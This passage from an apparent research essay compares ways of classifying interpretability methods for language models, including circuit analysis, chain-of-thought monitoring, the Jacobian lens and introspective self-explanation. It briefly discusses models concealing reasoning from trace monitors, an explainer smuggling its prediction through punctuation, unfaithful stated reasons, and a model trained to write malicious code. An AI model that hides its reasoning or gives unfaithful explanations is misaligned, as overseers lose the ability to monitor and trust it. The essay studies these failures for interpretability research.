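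This position paper gives no experimental results for the proposal, though it cites 2025 work by Turpin and colleagues as an example of training for more faithful traces. Pres and colleagues note that a model might satisfy the objective by giving cautious answers that never contradict each other, so they want to combine this objective with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also note that consistency might reduce performance on tasks that need flexibility, and they cite experiments in which consistency training made models *more* inclined to agree with users.

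### Does an informative trace pass the design test?

Developers train a model with either objective to make it easier to understand, so the model passes the design test as stated. It fails stricter versions of the test. Rudin usually expects a constraint on the model's form, and Molnar's third edition requires a training algorithm that searches only among interpretable models. A reward meets neither standard, because it makes informative traces more likely without excluding any models.

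A readable trace can still be built in even if later training could remove it. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers have small circuits because a step in their training repeatedly sets most weights to zero. If training continued without that step, those weights could become nonzero again. The more important difference between sparsity and a readable trace is how people can check for them. Anyone with the weights can count how many are nonzero, but finding out whether a trace is informative takes an experiment, and the result depends on the monitor and the task.

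The case for calling a readable trace built in is weaker for an ordinary reasoning model, whose traces are readable mainly because it learned from human writing. Nobody chose that writing to make the model interpretable. However, a developer who keeps graders from seeing the traces is shaping training to keep the model understandable, which gives the case some support under the design test.

Developers have a good reason to prefer this restraint. A trace is useful evidence partly because nobody has rewarded the model for how it looks. Once a judge scores traces during training, higher scores may mean that the traces are more informative or only that they suit the judge better, and the developer can't easily tell which. Lipton gave the same warning about post-hoc explanations optimised to placate people. Pres and colleagues' proposal is more exposed to this problem because they suggest using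 language models to judge consistency. Anwar and colleagues avoid monitor feedback for this reason, and also cite earlier work in which rewarding models directly for a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

Leaving traces alone has drawbacks too, as Astra shows if OpenAI is right that there was no grading pressure. OpenAI is looking for ways to train for monitorability without encouraging concealment, and for alternatives such as monitoring activations. It also says it won't accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to situations outside its training. Developers can reasonably call a readable trace built in for a particular version of a model, but they would have to retest the claim after each round of training.

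## What classification would fit both methods better?

Each of the seven cases below has a different profile on the four tests. A question mark means a reasonable person could defend the opposite label.

| Case | Timing | Design | Identity | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic |
| Saliency map | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc? | Post-hoc |
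| Modular addition circuit | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Intrinsic? | Intrinsic |
| Attribution graph | Post-hoc | Post-hoc | Post-hoc? | Intrinsic? |
| Circuit in a weight-sparse model | Post-hoc | Intrinsic | Intrinsic? | Intrinsic |
| Chain of thought the answer needs | Post-hoc? | Intrinsic? | Intrinsic | Post-hoc? |
| After-the-fact self-explanation | Post-hoc | Intrinsic? | Post-hoc | Post-hoc |

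The doubtful entries have various causes:

- A network never uses its saliency map, but the gradient behind the map comes straight from the network's weights.
- The parts of the addition circuit and the weight-sparse circuit belong to their networks, but people wrote the descriptions and may have made mistakes.
- An attribution graph is made of features from a replacement model, but researchers check it on the original.
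- The graph describes a mechanism with gaps in it, because the method takes attention patterns as given and can't trace anything back beyond an error term.
- A chain of thought comes after training but before the answer.
- Both kinds of written explanation are readable because the model learned from human writing, which nobody chose for that purpose.
- A chain the answer needs often contains real intermediate results, but it doesn't show how the network got from one to the next.

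The timing test separates only the decision tree from everything else. Sorting by timing alone puts the addition circuit in the same class as a saliency map, although the circuit explains how a network adds and the map only shows which parts of the input an output is sensitive to.

### Circuits and chains of thought change places

Circuit analysis comes close to transparency under Lipton's content test because it is meant to describe how the model works. Written reasoning is closer to his post-hoc class. It may be useful and even true, but it reveals little about the computation inside the network.

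The order can reverse if we ask whether the explanation itself helps to produce the answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied would add just as well if they had never written down the formula it uses. But when a model needs its chain of thought to work out that 391 isn't prime, it uses the same line that a person reads, "17 × 23 = 391". By this standard, which is a strict reading of the identity test, the chain belongs with the decision tree, and the written account of the circuit belongs with the saliency map. On a looser reading, the things described only have to take part in the computation, so the circuit and the chain both pass.

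Chains of thought fit imperfectly in Lipton's post-hoc class. His game-playing example used a separately trained explainer whose words had no effect on the play. When a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain does affect the result, so it resembles the explainer's output only in being text.

Even the verdict on content depends on what counts as the model. If the model is the network, and explaining it means explaining a single pass through its layers, the chain leaves out nearly everything. But if it is the whole system that writes text, reads it back and continues, the written steps are part of how that system works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the boundary around the network and exclude the software that picks tokens. That suits people who study networks, but a company that deploys the whole system has good reason to draw a wider boundary.

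### Four other ways to sort the cases

A better scheme would classify all seven cases without contradiction, and its categories would help people decide how much to trust an explanation. Four published schemes are worth trying.

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they explain: weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations. They then sort them by whether they work during training (intrinsic) or after it (post hoc). They argue that how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to engineers than when they use it.

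*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety: A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) classifies interpretability methods by whether they only observe the model or also intervene on it, whether they apply during or after training, how much of the network they cover, and how complete an explanation they give.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues) adds three paradigms to the intrinsic and post-hoc ones. In the first, developers train a model so that an explanation method becomes faithful to it. In the second, they design a model so that anyone can measure how faithful explanations of it are. In the third, the model produces its own explanation along with its prediction.

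Søgaard would replace the split between intrinsic and post-hoc methods with one between forward and backward methods, and keep his distinction between local and global methods. A backward method sends gradients or similar scores from the output back through the network, and a forward method doesn't.

The next table shows where the seven cases would go. Some entries extend a scheme's definitions to cases that its authors didn't discuss.

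| Case | By part of the network | By four dimensions | By paradigm | By scope and direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short decision tree | No place | No place | Intrinsic | No place |
| Saliency map | No place | No place | Post-hoc | Local, backward |
| Modular addition circuit | Subnetworks, post hoc | Intervention, post-hoc, global, comprehensive | Post-hoc | Global, direction varies |
| Attribution graph | Subnetworks, post hoc | Observation and intervention, post-hoc, local, partial | Post-hoc | Global, direction varies |
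| Circuit in a weight-sparse model | Subnetworks, intrinsic and post hoc | Intervention, intrinsic and post-hoc, local, partial | No clear place | Global, direction varies |
| Chain of thought the answer needs | Representations, intrinsic | No place | Self-explaining | Local, forward |
| After-the-fact self-explanation | Representations, intrinsic | No place | Self-explaining | Local, forward |

Most of the gaps come from deliberate limits on scope. Three of the schemes cover only neural networks, so they have no place for a decision tree. Räuker and colleagues also leave out methods that attribute an output to parts of the input, such as saliency maps. Bereska and Gavves discuss these maps separately, as "attributional" interpretability. Their table of methods has no row for chains of thought. These limits are sensible for a survey, but they remove the contrast the old labels were meant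 to express, between a model that people can read directly and one that has to be explained.

The weight-sparse model is hard to classify because its builders prepared it for a later analysis. Räuker and colleagues class sparsity as intrinsic and circuit analysis as post hoc, so a circuit in a sparse network gets both labels. Bereska and Gavves explain the combination better by treating intrinsic methods as ways of making a network easier to reverse engineer, which is what OpenAI's researchers were trying to do. But the intrinsic label describes what the builders did, which may not have made the network easier to interpret. Räuker and colleagues cite one study in which removing weights from networks didn't make individual neurons more interpretable.

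Written explanations are harder to classify. Räuker and colleagues class self-explaining models as intrinsic, including large language models that explain themselves when prompted. They compare this to asking a person what they are thinking instead of studying their brain, but they say it is very unclear how accurately such explanations describe the model's decision. An explanation requested after the answer is post-hoc by timing, identity and content, so the intrinsic label here seems to mean only that the model produced the explanation.

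The other two schemes that cover written explanations also put a chain of thought that the answer depends on in the same category as an explanation written too late to affect the answer. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues cite the chain-of-thought experiments by Turpin's and Lanham's groups as evidence about self-explanations in general. Søgaard's scheme classifies both kinds of text as local and forward because reading them requires no gradients or fitted parameters.

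A category for reasoning that comes before the answer would separate those two cases, but it would still group chains of thought that the answer depends on with chains written when the answer was already settled. Only an experiment on the particular question can tell them apart, and all four schemes classify methods rather than individual chains.

Finer distinctions of the usual sort wouldn't help either. Speith proposes combining the existing taxonomies into one with separate dimensions for stage, scope, output format and so on, and lets a method belong to several categories at once. This would prevent many of the contradictions, but both kinds of written explanation would still count as "textual", and no dimension would show whether the text affected the answer. Speith also warns that more dimensions make a taxonomy less useful as an overview, and cites one earlier proposal with over 30.

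### What the categories say about trust

Two of the new paradigms in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* concern trust directly, because they describe something that developers do to secure faithfulness.

To train a model to be explained faithfully, researchers usually start with a method that produces an explanation from the input, for example by choosing the words that matter. They feed that explanation to the predictive model and train it to make predictions consistent with the explanation. People might otherwise use the same method post hoc, but here developers change the model to suit it.

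This can fail when researchers train the explainer and the predictor together, because the explainer can learn to encode the prediction in its choice of words. For example, it might pass on a comma from every favourable review and a full stop from every unfavourable one. The predictor would then get the right answer from the punctuation, and the explanation would be useless to a reader. Training the two separately helps, but the explanations may still be unfaithful on unfamiliar inputs. Anwar and colleagues guarded against a similar encoding when they trained models to write more informative traces.

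Models with measurable faithfulness are designed to make explanations easier to test. If a word was important to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction substantially. But an ordinary model has rarely seen text with words missing, so its prediction may change just because the input looks strange. To make the test fairer, researchers have trained versions of the language models RoBERTa and GPT-2 on incomplete inputs. They can then search for the explanation that scores best on this test. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues describe this as replacing an "inherently explainable" model with an "inherently measurable" one.

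The same idea might work for chains of thought, although they don't propose it. Developers could train a model on shortened and altered chains, so that tests like those by Lanham and colleagues would use text similar to what it had seen in training. Developers would still have to check that the chains derived the answer, which chains often stopped doing in the *CRoS* experiment.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues call the self-explaining paradigm potentially "quite dangerous", because a black box produces the explanation. People who write example explanations for training can't see how the model works, so training rewards explanations that convince people, whether or not they are faithful. When they wrote the paper, no known method could make self-explanations faithful. The paradigm is still attractive because the same weights produce the prediction and the explanation, so the model could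 in principle draw on everything that led to the prediction in its explanation.

The warning is sound for the explanation of carrying that Haiku gave after adding 36 and 59. It fits less well with METR's experiment, where the models almost always wrote out the main steps when the clue was too hard to use without writing anything down. The paradigm covers both situations, so a user can't judge from its name alone how much caution either one deserves.

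Bereska and Gavves's distinction between observation and intervention is more useful here, and it also applies to written reasoning. Reading a chain of thought is observation, while replacing it and checking whether the answer changes is intervention. Knowing which one was used helps a user judge the evidence behind an explanation.

But interventions can test different things. Bereska and Gavves describe a common technique that uses two prompts, such as "Colosseum in Rome" and "Eiffel Tower in Paris". Researchers copy an activation from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second. If the model now says Rome, the activation was sufficient to produce that answer. Copying from the second run into the first tests whether the activation was necessary. The two results can differ when a network has redundant parts, so a report needs to include the direction of the test as well as the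 fact that researchers intervened.

Some interventions are also stricter than others. In causal scrubbing, researchers swap activations that their hypothesis implies are interchangeable and check that the model performs as well as before. Bereska and Gavves rank this as the most permissive of three ways to test a hypothesis about a network. In the strictest, full causal abstraction, researchers treat the network and its explanation as causal models and check that they agree under interventions. Recording which test an explanation has passed would give users more information than recording whether it was post-hoc.

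Completeness is a less informative dimension because it partly reflects what a method is meant to achieve. Bereska and Gavves list sparse autoencoders as comprehensive because they are meant to separate features across the whole model, but the reconstruction always loses some information.

Søgaard concludes from his own scheme that only global methods can be unfaithful. A global method fits parameters to imitate something, so its error can be measured, though at best as an expected error on inputs like those used for fitting. This works well for transcoders, whose reconstruction error is a measure of that kind. A local method only reads off a quantity, such as a gradient, and Søgaard argues that people can misinterpret the quantity but that it can't be unfaithful.

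On this view, a chain of thought can't be unfaithful either, since the text is exactly what the model wrote. When GPT-3.5 gave a man's fidgeting as its reason for accusing him, anyone who took that sentence as a report of the cause would be the one making the mistake. This view is consistent, but it defines faithfulness too narrowly to be much help, because people who read chains of thought want to know whether they can take such sentences at face value.

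### Methods that turn activations into words

The Jacobian lens is harder to classify. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It starts from a network's activations, as circuit analysis does, but produces words that a person can read.

The lens is based on small changes. If researchers slightly alter the activations h at some layer ℓ while the model processes token t, the activations in the final layer also change, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of each of these changes. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

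J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

They then calculate a score for every token in the model's vocabulary,

scores = softmax(W·norm(J_ℓ·h)),

where norm rescales the activations, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into predictions, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. The tokens with the highest scores are the words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. The averaging is important because a Jacobian from one prompt would also reflect the particular use of a concept in that prompt.

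In one example, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model wrote only the count. The lens also showed "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the thoughts that people can put into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of planning where to shop, as opposed to the brain activity that controls breathing. The comparison is about function, and the paper takes no position on whether the models have experiences. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down.

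The four tests give another mixed profile for the lens:

- **Timing.** Researchers build the lens after training, but they can use it before the model has answered, even while it is still processing the question.
- **Design.** Nobody has to train the model to suit the lens.
- **Identity.** The activations are the model's own, but the lens replaces every later layer with a single matrix, so the word list partly depends on a substitute.
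- **Content.** The words indicate which concepts are active, without showing how the network computed them.

A word list also has the limitation that Chalmers identified in lists of concepts. Unlike the sentences of a chain of thought, it doesn't show how the concepts combine into a proposition. Gurnee and colleagues add that the lens covers only concepts named by a single token, and that its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers.

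Bereska and Gavves use four dimensions that fit this case well. They class the logit lens, an older tool that the Jacobian lens refines, as observational, post hoc, global and partial. The experiments that suppress representations would count as intervention. Räuker and colleagues are less decisive, since they put methods that interpret a transformer's token representations under a heading marked as both intrinsic and post hoc.

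The lens also blurs the distinction between local and global that Søgaard wanted to make exact. He says averaging a local method's results over many examples leaves the method local, and a Jacobian from one prompt is local because it involves no fitting. But the average of a set of matrices is also the matrix with the smallest total squared distance from them. Calculating it thus amounts to fitting parameters by minimising an objective over a sample, which is how he defines a global method.

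### When the model explains its own activations

Researchers could also train the model itself to translate its activations into words. Belinda Li of MIT calls this introspective interpretability in *Introspective Interpretability* (2026). Li considers a model introspective if its descriptions of itself are accurate, if changing either the descriptions or its behaviour changes the other, and if it has privileged access to itself.

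Privileged access means that a model can explain itself better than another model can explain it. Let s(A, B) be the accuracy of A's explanations of B. Then model M₁ has privileged access if

s(M₁, M₁) > s(M₂, M₁)

when both models have equal resources for training and for producing explanations, and equal access to M₁'s inputs and outputs. Without this condition, M₁ might predict its own behaviour just as an outsider would, by running M₁ and watching what it does.

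The criterion would have helped with Eftekharizadeh's experiment, where a model could have mentioned the expert just by rereading the question. A second model could do that too, so mentioning the expert would show privileged access only if the first model did it more accurately.

Training for introspection would also produce explanations that are post-hoc by timing but intrinsic by design. Suppose a medical model suggests acid reflux, and the user then asks what influenced the diagnosis. The explanation comes after the answer, but the developers have trained the model to give accurate explanations. Li describes such models as "trained to be explainable upfront".

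Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence for the causal part of the definition. They trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Removing the implanted representations largely undid the improvement.

Privileged access only requires a model to explain itself better than the best outsider can. A model whose explanations are correct 40% of the time has it if the best outsider is correct 30% of the time, even though most of the model's explanations are wrong. Li also requires accuracy but sets no threshold, and reports early evidence of privileged access for three kinds of explanation, with the greatest advantage when there was little training data. Keeping such a model's explanations accurate may be difficult, because training it to explain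 itself can change its behaviour and make the explanations used for training out of date.

Li also offers the most direct comparison of circuit analysis and chain-of-thought monitoring, placing methods by how faithful they are and how easily people can use them on large models. Complete reverse engineering is faithful but laborious, while chain-of-thought monitoring is easy to scale up but isn't guaranteed to be faithful. This summarizes the practical trade-off better than either "post-hoc" or "intrinsic" does. But it gives each method a single position, even though an attribution graph can leave much of an answer unexplained and a model can need its chain of thought to solve a hard problem.

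### The case for keeping the old split

The old labels describe methods for language models poorly, but they still describe a choice facing anyone who builds a model. A hospital that wants to predict strokes can train a short list of rules that staff can read, or train a network and try to explain it later. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar called these options proactive and retroactive. Rudin, who was concerned with high-stakes decisions, cared about the distinction because of this choice. A scheme that sorts methods by the part of a network they examine leaves out this choice, because the best option may be not to use a network.

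Many organisations have less choice in practice. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, insurers and lenders mostly use post-hoc explanations because they usually lack the expertise to build competitive interpretable models and so rely on ready-made models. The opposing argument is that their current preference shouldn't settle the matter, because an unexplained model can do serious damage and laws may come to require explanations that only an interpretable model can give.

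Organisations that use an opaque model still need ways to examine it. Statistical checks for bias cover only problems that somebody has thought of. One hospital's automated hiring system accepted only candidates with programming experience, although the job was to enter patient data into a computer. A standard test for bias by race or gender wouldn't cover this requirement, but an explanation of individual rejections might reveal it.

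There is also little reason to expect new categories to make explanations more faithful. Attention weights have raised doubts as a built-in explanation, and so have networks built from modules with names such as "find" and "filter", because each module was itself a black box that might not do what its name suggested. The newer approach of training a model and its explainer together soon had failures too. In each case, the category described what the designers intended, and researchers had to run experiments to find out whether the designers had succeeded.

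Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues accept much of this despite the title of their paper. They expect intrinsic and post-hoc methods to remain useful in some situations. They also approve of companies choosing a model because people can understand it, if the companies also measure whether its explanations are faithful.

Language models offer less favourable options for either building in interpretability or adding explanations later. The weight-sparse transformers take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and they still require a separate analysis. A hospital that only needs a risk score can use a short list of rules instead, but one that wants a system to answer questions about patients' written records has no comparably simple alternative.
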